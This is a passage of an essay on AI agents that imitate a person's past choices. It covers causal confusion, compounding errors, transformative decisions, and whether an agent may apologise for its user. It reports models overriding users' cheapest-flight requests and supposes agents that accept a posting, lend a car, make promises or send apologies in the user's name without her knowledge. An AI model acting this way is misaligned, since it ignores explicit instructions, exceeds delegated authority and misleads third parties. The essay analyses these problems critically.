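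They expected the problem to arise when a person's actions change slowly and the clone can work out the last action from its inputs. To test this, they trained clones on six simulated robot tasks and measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. The clones' actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks, and in one the prediction error was nearly 40 times smaller for the clone. The more predictable a clone was relative to the expert, the worse it tended to perform. One clone that was supposed to make a robot run never got it to start running.

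People's daily choices also come in long runs. Suppose someone's log covers 100 days, including a two-week holiday during which they answered no work email. An agent that repeats what the person did the day before will be wrong only on the first day of the holiday and the first day back. But if it takes over during the holiday and repeats what it did itself the day before, it will never answer work email.

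### When the reason is missing from the log

Stars are a false cue in the log, but a log can also leave out the real reason for a choice. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a clone that learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The human drivers responded partly to the tail lights of the car in front, which the drone could not see. In a simplified version, the right action depends on the tail light in a way that nobody can guess from the footage. The driver always acts correctly and earns an average reward of 1. A clone that perfectly reproduces how often the driver took each action, given what the drone saw, earns 0.5, and no other rule based on the footage would do better.

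Mara could have a similar reason. When a supplier sends a payment reminder, she might reply only if her accountant tells her by phone that the invoice is unpaid. If half of the invoices are unpaid, she will answer half of the reminders, with no visible pattern in the log. A clone that answers half of them at random will match her reply rate but make the wrong choice half the time.

Missing reasons do not always matter. Zhang and colleagues first show that behavioural cloning works if the clone has access to everything that affected the person's choice. They then give a weaker condition, which is roughly that a hidden reason is harmless if it affects the outcome only through the choice itself or through things the clone can observe. For example, Mara may reply in the morning or the evening depending on whether she got a seat on the train. If her correspondents don't care when they hear from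 her, an agent that picks times at random in the same proportions will do just as well.

If the developer knows only which factors affect which, this weaker condition is both necessary and sufficient for imitation. If the developer also has detailed statistics about the person's behaviour, imitation is sometimes possible even when the condition fails. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to tasks with several steps and proves that it is necessary there too.

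These results guarantee only that the clone will do as well as the person did. If Mara orders takeaways because she is tired, a clone that identifies this cause will still order them.

They also require somebody to supply a diagram of causes. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) show how much such a diagram can help. In one of their tasks, a simulated four-legged robot learns to cross a maze in which wind affects both its movement and its compass. Ordinary clones learned to turn according to the compass and ran into walls when the wind changed. Across all the tasks, ordinary methods almost always failed, while the best methods that used the diagram to discard misleading inputs reached about 90% of the expert's success rate. The researchers knew the correct diagram because they had designed the tasks themselves, but nobody has one for Mara's inbox.

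A person's history can partly make up for a reason missing from the data. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, consider a clone that learns to set air fares by copying human experts. The experts knew about seasonal events that the data leave out, but earlier fares give some indication of them. The data also reflect fluctuating costs that the experts did not know about when they set their margins. Shao and colleagues can separate the experts' policy from this noise if the noise is added to the recorded fare and its effects end after a known time. Even then, the clone can at best average over what the experts might have known.

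### An agent that learns from its own messages

Once a surrogate agent starts acting, its own actions enter the record. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, to explain why this can mislead the agent. A model learns from an expert who always knows where the prize is, so in its data, the box the expert opens always contains the prize. The model then has to choose without knowing. It picks a box at random, treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and becomes certain that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is still one half.

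The same thing could happen in Mara's sent folder. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to prefer a formal or an informal tone with a new client. People who prefer formality write formally 90% of the time, and the others do so 10% of the time. The agent picks a formal tone at random and sends the message from her account. If it later reads the message as hers, the probability that she prefers formality rises to 90%. After a second formal message, it is

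0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 99%.

Mara has not written a word to this client, so the probability should still be 50%.

Ortega and colleagues propose treating the agent's own actions as interventions, written do(action), and learning only from what happens afterwards. If Mara rewrites a formal message, that is evidence about her. The researchers compared the two approaches in a simulated choice among five slot machines, with three runs of 20 rounds each. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two runs. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up choosing mostly the best machine in all three.

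The effect is small when the agent has plenty of other information about what the person wants. When the effect matters, more recordings of the person will not remove it. Ortega and colleagues argue that the agent needs either assumptions about the hidden reasons or an expert who can say what they would have done in the situations the agent's own actions lead to.

### Whether larger models have solved the problem

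Scale has helped in at least one setting. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained clones with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on thousands of hours of people playing video games. To test whether a clone was responding to the screen or just continuing its previous actions, they replaced some frames with frames from another scene and measured how much its predictions changed. Larger clones generally responded more to the screen, and so did clones trained on more data, except when data were very scarce. The test does not show whether a clone was responding to the right things on the screen.

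Yue and colleagues also built a simple version of the brake-light problem, in which deeper networks learned more quickly to brake for the obstacle and ignore the light. This was possible because the driver in the training data brakes when an obstacle first appears, while the light is still off, and stops braking when the obstacle goes away, while the light is still on. A few frames like these are enough to distinguish the cue from the reason. In Mara's log, the stars and the replies always occur together, so even a larger network trained only on that log would have no basis for distinguishing between the two explanations.

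A language model has an advantage here because its training data includes a great deal about how people use email. It could probably infer that people star messages after making a decision about them. It would have more trouble with a private habit, such as Mara's use of a folder called "K2" for messages she has already decided to answer.

Large robot models still have this problem. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes models that were supposed to pack a burger and then fries but went straight to the fries. It attributes the error to the models treating regularities in their training data as fixed rules. According to *BPP* (2026), adding history to the input of robots trained by imitation still often makes them perform worse, and copying past actions is only one of the false patterns they learn.

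Language models can also repeat their own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The models made more new errors as the planted ones increased, including models with more than 200 billion parameters that were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct. Models that reason before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

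This is similar to causal confusion but not the same, since the models had no person to imitate. It does suggest that reasoning before acting can stop an agent from continuing its own pattern, which increasing model size alone did not do. But the agent would not learn about Mara's phone calls with her accountant by reasoning.

### Removing false cues, and what it costs a user

If a developer knows that a cue is false, the simplest remedy is to delete it, as with the covered dashboard. It is harder to know which cues to delete. Ten features give 1,024 possible sets to keep, and camera images give far too many to try.

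Statistical tests on the record may not distinguish real causes from false cues. De Haan and colleagues measured how much each input in MountainCar revealed about the expert's next action once the previous situation and action were known. The two real causes and the false cue all revealed almost nothing, and the false cue revealed slightly more than either cause.

They therefore trained a single network to act on any subset of the inputs and looked for the best subset in two ways. First, they let the network act with different subsets and compared the total scores. This took tens of attempts in MountainCar and Hopper, and in two of the three Atari games it completely corrected for the false cue. A surrogate agent has no such score, and each attempt would apply a possibly bad rule to Mara's real correspondence.

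Other researchers have tried to reduce the clone's reliance on false cues during training, which requires nothing from the user. *Object-Aware Regularization* hides whole objects in the image at random to keep the clone from depending on any one of them. This raised the average score from 73% to 106% of a human player's across 27 Atari games with the previous action displayed on screen. Wen and colleagues' method removes information about the previous action unless it helps to predict the next one. But Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that hiding objects at random only weakens a clone's reliance on a false cue.

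Hiding the stars at random would force Mara's agent to learn something about senders and subjects too. But a hidden star would have to be recorded differently from a missing one, or the agent would treat each new message as one Mara had looked at and decided not to answer.

The second way of finding the best subset was to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate rules disagreed most. In MountainCar and Hopper, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about situations the clone gets into. To reach similar scores, DAgger needed hundreds of questions in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. But asking the expert did not work in the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is not the same as scoring well.

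Mara could answer a few such questions. The agent could show her an unstarred message from a colleague she usually answers and ask whether to reply, and a yes would be strong evidence against the rule about stars. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining sets of features, ten questions would be enough to narrow the 1,024 possible sets to one. But people do not always answer consistently, and few questions split the sets so evenly. She would also have to read each message and decide what to do about it, which is the work she wanted the agent to take over.

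## Situations the record does not contain

Even a clone that responds to the right cues will meet situations in which the person it acts for never made a choice. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those in which it acts. An agent can cause the shift itself, when a small mistake leads it into a situation the person never faced. The shift can also come from outside, when somebody asks the person for something new. Researchers know a good deal about limiting the damage from an agent's own mistakes, but much less about how it should respond to a new request.

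### How small errors grow

Suppose an agent arranging one of Mara's work trips enters the wrong date for the meeting. It books a train for that day and tells the client when to expect her, and the client writes back, confused. Mara never made this mistake, so her log contains no reply to such an email, and the agent's next step is more likely to be wrong too.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how far such errors can add up. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let e be the clone's average error rate per step in the situations that the person reached. If a step can cost at most 1, an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell limits the extra cost of using the clone to

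T²e.

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The clone would make only 0.1 errors per task if it always stayed in familiar situations. In the worst case, all of that risk falls on the first step, so in one task out of ten the clone goes wrong immediately and makes an error on each of the 100 steps. That averages 10 errors per task. If the risk is the same at every step, the average is about half as much, because a later mistake leaves fewer steps to get wrong.

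Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The clone learns from the person's record and then starts to act, and the person says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The developer adds these answers to the data, retrains the clone and repeats the process. The extra cost is then at most about

uTe,

where e is now the error rate in situations the clone itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong step can cost if the person takes over afterwards. If u is 1, the cost in the example falls from 10 to 0.1.

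The size of u depends on whether the person can recover from the clone's mistakes. Mara can correct a wrong date with one email. If the clone sends a client's confidential offer to a competitor, she may not be able to repair the damage. In that case u could be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee would be no better than the original one.

Developers have recently revived the method for agents built on language models, where one early mistake can ruin a long task. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter agent scored 27.3% on software engineering tasks, more than published agents twice its size. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a variant where an expert model takes over from the learner at a random point and finishes the task. The expert in these projects is another model, so developers can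 get as many answers from it as they like, while Mara's agent would have to ask Mara.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

The T²e limit takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain behavioural cloning can avoid quadratic growth under certain conditions. The developer fits the clone by maximising the usual sum of log probabilities, and the clone applies one rule at every step. The person always makes the same choice in the same situation, and one of the candidate policies matches the person exactly. A longer task then provides more examples of the rule, so the error rate falls as T rises. With n recorded tasks and N candidate policies, the extra cost is at most roughly

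R log N / n,

where R is the most that a whole task can cost. If a task simply succeeds or fails, R is 1 however many steps it takes.

Few people are this consistent. If someone chooses partly at random, the limit weakens to about R√(log N / n), and the number of recordings needed for a given level of performance grows with the square of R. When every step can add 1 to the loss, R equals T, so growth is again quadratic in T in the worst case.

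A clone's error can also start growing with the length of the task again when none of the available policies matches the person. This might apply to Mara's clone because she bases some replies on phone calls that her log leaves out. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that a clone fitted in the usual way may drift further from the person as tasks get longer, even when another available policy would have stayed close. This problem affects any method that adds up errors step by step, including methods that question the person along the way. Other methods avoid it in principle but take an impractical amount of computation.

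Mistakes in the record create a different difficulty. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much data a clone needs to perform as well as an expert who slips at random would without the slips. If the clone learns only from recordings, the amount can grow exponentially with the length of the task, because recordings without slips become rare. If the expert slips on 5% of steps, only about one in 170 recordings of a 100-step task will have no slips, and only about one in 28,500 recordings of a 200-step task. If the expert can say what to do in the situations the clone reaches, the amount of data needed grows much more slowly, even though those answers also contain slips.

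This result depends on the slips being random. If Mara always thinks airline B's fare excludes a bag, she will make the same mistake when her agent asks which flight to book.

When actions vary continuously, as in steering, a clone's errors can grow exponentially even without slips. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this for a broad class of simple clones in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and recordings that do not show which system is real. Any such clone that imitates the recordings closely will make one of the systems unstable. A clone that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not be imitating the expert. Ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

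Surrogate agents mostly choose between distinct options, such as accepting or declining an invitation, so this proof does not apply to them directly. But the records they rely on can also cover too narrow a range of situations to show which of two explanations of the person's choices is right.

### Mara's work trips

Mara accepted all 30 of the work trips in her log, and each one got her home the same night. Her employer now offers her a three-month posting abroad. Her agent could have learned the rule "accept work travel" or the rule "accept if home by night". Both match every trip, but they give opposite answers about the posting. A third rule, "accept up to a week away", fits equally well:

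| Invitation | Accept work travel | Accept if home by night | Accept up to a week away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 trips in the log | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Another day trip | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A two-day conference | Accept | Decline | Accept |
| A three-month posting | Accept | Decline | Decline |

More day trips cannot show which of the three rules is right, because all three make the same prediction about them. If each rule allows a 5% chance of an unexplained refusal, each acceptance by Mara has a probability of 0.95 under all three. It multiplies the relative odds of any two rules by 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so even 300 more acceptances would leave the odds unchanged. Testing the rules on held-out day trips would not help either, since all three would get the same score.

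If Mara accepted an invitation to a two-day conference, the agent could discard "accept if home by night", but the other two rules would still lead to different decisions about the posting. To choose between them, the agent would need to see how she responds to an offer of a much longer stay, and she may get only one of those in her career.

None of the rules has to involve a false cue like the stars in Mara's inbox. She may have accepted the trips because they let her get home at night, or getting home may never have mattered to her because every trip allowed it.

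De Haan and colleagues asked about the cases where candidate rules disagree most. An agent using this method would immediately ask Mara about the posting. It clearly should ask her about such an important offer, but it was supposed to be able to answer that question from her record.

### What fills the gap

An agent built on a language model may well answer without asking unless it is told to ask. The 30 trips don't change the relative odds of the rules, so the answer depends on the model's prior, the odds it started with. That prior comes largely from patterns in its training data about people in general. Suppose the prior implies that 70% of people who readily take day trips for work would also accept a long posting. The agent will give Mara a 70% chance of accepting, and will do the same for anyone else with her record, including someone who comes home every night to look after a parent.

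In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, giving a clone a person's full record barely improved its accuracy, so general assumptions account for most of what clones get right. These assumptions can be wrong even about the average person. Even with the full records, the clones' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes. Di Cursi and colleagues also found that their clones did not consistently improve when given more of a person's Facebook posts.

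An agent can also fill gaps in the record with assumptions about a type of person. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 experiments in which 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes to invented users. The models could look up a user's profile or read the user's emails, which revealed traits such as wealth, health and employment. All the users were called Alex, and the models chose from the same 200 options for each.

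For identical requests, 8 of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall, with an average gap of $198 for flights from Denver to Chicago. Compared with a test in which the models knew nothing about the user, personal information raised the average price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for low-income users across the models.

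Models from different companies tended to make similar recommendations for the same users. Even among the wealthy users, correlations between the recommendations of GPT, Gemini and Qwen models ranged from 0.74 to 0.95. This suggests that the recommendations reflect similar assumptions about what people of a given type want, presumably because the models were trained on similar text.

Those assumptions might sometimes be right, since wealthier people may prefer more expensive flights. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the recommendations made users worse off. The evidence is clearer for users who asked for the cheapest flight, because some models overrode that request. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users, while the gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When users set a $200 limit,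 the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Hiding a user's financial information almost removed the gap, but hiding other traits sometimes widened it. When GPT-5.5 could not see the user's employment, its gap for insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because it relied more on the remaining clues. The gap may be smaller for real users, since each invented user was clearly rich or poor.

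Mara's agent could make the same kind of inference about the posting. If it finds an email about her salary, it might predict that she will do what well-paid professionals usually do, but her salary is poor evidence of whether she minds being away at night.

### Choices that change the person choosing

Even complete information about Mara's present preferences might not settle the matter, because the posting could change them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines Dracula inviting someone to become a vampire. No human can know what that would be like. The vampires all recommend it, but becoming vampires may have changed what they want.

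More ordinary examples include having a first child and moving for a job to a country with a very different culture. Three months abroad may be too short to change a person's life plans, but some people return from a posting with quite different ones.

The usual way to make a decision is to estimate how good each outcome would be for you and how likely it is. Paul argues that nobody can make the first estimate before a transformative experience if what matters is what the new life would be like. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) concludes that it is not rational to choose either to have a child or to remain childless based on projections of what that life would be like.

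A change in preferences also makes it unclear which preferences should count. Suppose Mara would score the two options like this:

| When she is asked | Taking the posting | Staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| Now, or later if she stays | 3 | 6 |
| After taking the posting | 8 | 4 |

Her log could at best reveal the first row, which favours staying. But she will be glad of her choice whether she goes or stays, so asking which one she would endorse afterwards does not help. Although her present preferences are the only ones she has when she decides, it is not obvious that they should overrule the ones she would live with afterwards.

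Several philosophers reject Paul's claim about what people can know beforehand. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes similar replies. Someone who has eaten green and red grapes can reasonably guess how a yellow one tastes, and someone who helped raise a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. Paul answers that if the earlier experience was similar enough, the new one would not be transformative for that person.

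The agent can still learn a lot from Mara's past. If she once spent a year studying abroad, the agent should take that into account, even though her log of work trips doesn't include it.

Other people's experiences are also useful, but they can be hard to apply to a particular person. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss in which half of all people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who is unsure whether they will have an epidural cannot simply put their own chance of describing it that way at 50%. An agent that relies on how people in general feel about postings has a similar problem. Mara's 30 returns by nightfall might show that she belongs to an unusual group, or they might only reflect the train timetable.

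### People extrapolate too

A defender of behavioural matching could reply that Mara is no better placed than her agent. She has made the same 30 trips and may never have lived abroad, so she also has to extrapolate from her past. This is largely right as a point about evidence. Mara knows things her log leaves out, such as how she felt on the late trains home, but a more detailed log could reduce that advantage.

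Unlike a clone, Mara can make up her mind. Suppose her past suggests a 90% chance that she will decline the posting. That gives an agent predicting her choice a strong reason to answer "decline", but it gives Mara no reason to decline. She can ask whether she still wants to protect being home at night or whether it was just a routine that suited an earlier job. As she thinks about it, she may come to care more about living in another country. If she then decides to go, she has settled the question, whether or not there was already a fact about what she would choose.

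A clone built on a language model can weigh the same considerations Mara would, perhaps more thoroughly. But if its task is to choose as she would, its conclusion is still a prediction of hers, and it is wrong if she concludes something else. Mara's own decision could turn out badly, but it could not be wrong in that way because it is not a prediction.

Deciding also changes what happens next. Once Mara has committed to the posting, she can find a tenant for her flat and start learning the language, which makes the posting more likely to go well. If the agent accepts on her behalf because it predicts she would, she may not have made that commitment.

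If she told the agent to decide for her, its authority to accept or decline would come from that instruction and not from the 30 trips.

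## Acts that mean something different when an AI performs them

Even if a surrogate agent could predict every choice its principal would make, acting on those predictions could still be wrong, because some acts mean something different when someone else performs them. Mara's agent can pay her gas bill as well as she can, but it cannot visit her grandmother in hospital for her, even if it correctly predicts that she would spend the afternoon there.

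A log of someone's choices doesn't show whether it matters who performs an act. Suppose Mara has cancelled plans with her friend Ben nine times and written to apologise each time. Her log fits both the rule "after a cancellation, Ben gets an apology in Mara's words" and the rule "after a cancellation, Mara apologises to Ben". When she cancels a tenth time, an agent following the first rule will write an apology in her style and send it at once, while an agent following the second might remind her to write. Mara wrote all nine apologies herself, so her log cannot settle which rule the agent should follow.

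### Effort as evidence of care

An apology costs its writer some time and discomfort, and people who care about a friend are more willing to pay that cost. Suppose Ben thinks it equally likely that Mara does or doesn't care about letting him down. He expects her to write with probability 0.9 if she cares and 0.3 if she doesn't. When a message arrives, the probability that she cares rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

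If Ben knows that an agent apologises after every cancellation, the message would have come either way, and the probability stays at 50%.

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested whether labelling a message as AI-assisted changes what readers infer about the sender's warmth. They asked 119 people to imagine organising a neighbourhood event that went badly, and showed them a message from a friend called John. Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write as John had. The message's score was the first rating divided by the sum of the two, so 0.5 meant it was no evidence either way. John's apology scored 0.75 on average, but 0.50 when it was labelled as partly written with AI help. With the same label, a message blaming the participant moved from 0.39 to 0.50, although that change was not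 statistically significant.

In a second study, 280 people rated John's warmth on a scale from 1 to 7:

| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered the ratings for thanks and apologies but made no significant difference to the other two. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI help weakens the evidence a message gives about its sender, whether that evidence is favorable or unfavorable. Participants' explanations fit this conclusion. Half were that John needed help finding the words, and very few were that he did not care.

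A perfect clone seems to avoid this problem. If it apologises only when Mara would have, its messages are as good a guide to her character as her own. If Ben knows the clone is this accurate, he can infer that Mara is the sort of person who would have written to him, even though she has not thought about him all evening.

Effort may therefore be more than evidence of appreciation. The philosopher Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, argues that writing a thank-you note is itself an act of appreciation, so some of what the recipient values is missing when someone else writes it. Weirich imagines a person who sends a new partner a love letter they wrote for the previous one. The sender wrote every word, probably with real feeling, but without the new partner in mind.

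### How people judge those who delegate

*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six pre-registered studies with 3,935 British participants, covering tasks from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Participants often thought less of someone who used AI, especially for personal tasks. They saw people who used it for those tasks as lazier, and as less caring, authentic and trustworthy. They also thought less of the work itself.

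According to an earlier version of the paper, the studies separated using AI as a tool from handing over the whole task, and also looked at whether admitting to AI use helped. Gonzales, in *Using AI for apologies could cause 'Canadian Sorry' to lose its soul*, describes a best case in which someone used AI only for ideas and feedback and was open about it. For love letters, vows and apologies, participants still rated this person as less moral, warm and authentic than someone who had used no AI. For code and recipes, the same use did not affect judgements of morality or warmth, but participants thought the person had made less effort.

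People can think much less of a sender when they learn that AI wrote the entire message. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans one of four emails, such as a thank-you note from a close friend or a job application. Participants who learned that the sender had generated the whole email with AI had an impression of the sender 1.69 standard deviations lower than those who learned that the sender had written every word.

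Even a small amount of AI help can change how people see the writer. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025), 261 Japanese readers rated a text's writer before and after learning what share of it AI had supposedly written or edited. Ratings fell as the share rose. Trust, likability and perceived caring fell most for messages such as letters of thanks or encouragement to a friend in hospital. One reader, told that AI had contributed 10% of an apology, doubted that the apology was sincere.

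Participants in these experiments judged people they did not know. Ben has known Mara for years and can judge her by much more than one message, so he might be more forgiving, but he might also be more hurt.

### Apologies, promises and consent

Some things people say are also actions. J. L. Austin called these performative utterances, and apologies are a standard example. A performative utterance can fail even when every word is right, as when someone who is not the umpire calls a player out.

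Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, use this idea to argue that chatbots cannot apologise for their own mistakes. They draw on the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest apologies. An agent writing to Ben could provide some of these by describing what happened, saying why it was wrong and making sure that the message reached him. But Mara herself has to feel regret, accept responsibility and commit to doing better. If the agent writes "I feel terrible about this" while she is in a meeting and has forgotten about dinner, the sentence is false.

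Unlike those chatbots, Mara's agent writes on behalf of a person who can mean the apology. If Mara reads the message and means it, she has apologised to Ben even though she did not choose the words, but nobody has apologised to him if she never sees it.

Promises work in a similar way. Mara usually ends her apologies by offering to cook the following week, so when the agent apologizes for her, it makes the same offer. Ben keeps the evening free. But Mara has not promised anything herself, and unless the agent tells her about the offer, she will probably make other plans.

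When an act needs someone's consent, it may not matter at all how accurately an agent can predict her answer. A neighbour who takes Mara's car because she would certainly have said yes has still taken it without permission. An agent that lends the car for her, based only on the nine times she lent it before, has no more right to lend it than the neighbour had to take it. As with the posting abroad, the agent would need an instruction giving it that authority, and the nine loans could then help it decide as she would wish.

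### Being there in person

Mara's grandmother wants Mara to visit her in the hospital. The agent can book a taxi there or send flowers, and it might write kinder messages than Mara does, but none of these can replace a visit from Mara.

The title of one study, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, states its main finding. In one of the experiments, participants thought the AI's replies showed more effort than the human ones, so they apparently valued a reply from a person for some reason other than how much effort it seemed to take.

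A vote also depends on who casts it. If the agent knew for certain how Mara would vote, the count would be the same whether she or the agent cast her ballot. But if everyone's agent did this, officials could get the correct total by adding up the predictions without holding an election, and the voters would not have decided anything. Voting by proxy is different, because the voter chooses the proxy and can give instructions.

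### Choices that matter as one's own

An agent could fill in Mara's crossword exactly as she would have, including the mistakes, but this would spoil her Sunday morning because she wants to solve it herself.

A crossword is an easy case because nobody does one just to have it finished. Chores are harder because delegating them leaves more time for things that matter. But *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* argues that even dull choices exercise skills such as comparing options, deliberating and self-control, which people may lose if they stop making those choices. Whether this happens with surrogate agents is an empirical question, but it could plausibly happen with apologies. Mara may think of them as a chore, yet writing the ninth one may have made her notice how often she lets Ben down.

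People may also start to copy their agents. For *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 social media users about eight imagined uses of clones, such as replying to friends' posts or turning down invitations. They also built chatbots from six participants' messages and had those participants' friends talk to the chatbots. Some participants expected to pick up habits from their clones, by learning from a conversation that went well or by feeling they had to keep up the manner their friends had got used to. These were guesses, since none of them had lived with a clone. If they are right, a rising match rate could partly mean that the person is becoming more like the agent.

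### Mara's tenth apology

Mara cancels dinner with Ben at six one evening. Her AI agent immediately sends him the same apology, word for word, that she would have written herself at ten that night.

| | Mara writes at ten | The agent sends at six |
|---|---|---|
| For Ben | He has a message that Mara stopped to write | He has the same words sooner, but Mara may not have thought about him |
| For Mara | She has to consider what she did and whether to keep doing it | She saves twenty minutes and may not know what she has said |
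| For their later dealings | They both know about the apology and the offer to cook | Ben may mention a message that Mara has never seen |

In Liu and colleagues' interviews, people liked the idea of a clone keeping up their friendships but were less happy about dealing with a friend's clone. Several said they would be displeased, and one thought it could affect whether they wanted to continue the relationship. Owners said that if a clone caused trouble, they would take responsibility and contact the friend themselves. So if the tenth message goes wrong, Mara will have to write to the friend herself. But she may not find out, because participants who imagined being the recipient would often let a minor problem pass.

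If Ben has not yet heard by six that dinner is off, the agent can tell him then so that he doesn't set out for the restaurant. That information is equally useful from anyone, but the apology can wait until Mara can make it herself.

A reminder later in the evening would leave the apology entirely to Mara. The agent could also ask what she wants to say, and mention that this is the tenth time. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) suggests that people may welcome this kind of help. Most of the people interviewed for it, who had all used AI for advice on communicating with others, saw someone else's use of it as a sign of effort. One almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. The mother had gone to some trouble, but Mara would not have if her agent sent the message by itself. The findings also come only from people who had used such advice, and Ben may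 not have.

A draft is riskier. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which AI suggestions helped people express more empathy to someone seeking support, especially if they had found this difficult. But in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people who used AI to answer vaccine-sceptical posts found their messages more effective but less authentic. Only those who wrote with the AI without guidance felt that their messages reflected their own thoughts significantly less. If Mara wants a draft, the agent should probably ask her some questions first.

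### Secretaries and printed cards

People have long had help with personal messages. Secretaries have written condolence letters, and shops sell cards with apologies printed inside. If that help is acceptable, it is hard to see why help from Mara's agent should be different.

The worry about machine-written love letters predates AI. Collins's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* mentions George Bernard Shaw's 1898 play *Candida*, in which a character jokes about a device for writing love letters, then wonders whether the letters would mean anything. Weirich argues that human ghostwriters raise the same objection. A teenager whose mother writes his apology has avoided the same task as someone who uses ChatGPT.

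Anyone can see that the verse in a greeting card is printed, so nobody thinks the sender wrote it or takes it as evidence of care. The sender still had to remember the occasion, choose the card and sign it. An AI agent that sends the card takes over those tasks too.

The comparison with secretaries works better for business correspondence, where readers do not expect the signer of a letter to have written it. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which users of AI writing tools found them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they were close to. An agent could therefore reasonably apologise to a supplier for a late payment if Mara has authorised it to.

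### If expectations change

Attitudes to AI may also become more relaxed as more people use it. Nakano and colleagues found that readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it, which suggests that familiarity could help. But use alone has not been enough so far. In Zhu and Molnar's sample, 46% had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks, yet people who knew the sender had used AI still judged the sender harshly. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* also reports lower judgements of AI users' moral character across samples from three countries, though none of these findings show how people will react in ten years.

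If everyone came to assume that an agent wrote any apology they received, Ben would no longer feel deceived or insulted by Mara's, but he would not learn much about her from it either. He would probably look for another sign that she cared, such as a phone call. There is a hint of this in Nakano and colleagues' results, where some readers thought more highly of an author after learning that AI had written none of the text. New expectations could make written apologies safe to delegate, but the agent would then have to leave the phone calls to Mara.

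### If Ben never finds out

Mara could keep quiet about the agent. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that this would usually work. Participants who heard nothing about AI rated the sender as highly as those who knew that the sender had written every word. A further group learned that either was possible. On a standardised scale, average impressions were 0.39 for the human writer, −0.94 for the AI user and 0.13 when people were unsure. If the last figure is a weighted average of the other two, the implied probability of AI use was

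(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 20%.

Even after a prompt to consider AI, people seem to have thought it fairly unlikely.

Secrecy therefore avoids the penalty, but only because the recipient believes something false. Ben thinks better of Mara because he believes she wrote to him herself. If she knows this and says nothing, she is deceiving him. If she doesn't know about the message, her agent has misled him in her name.

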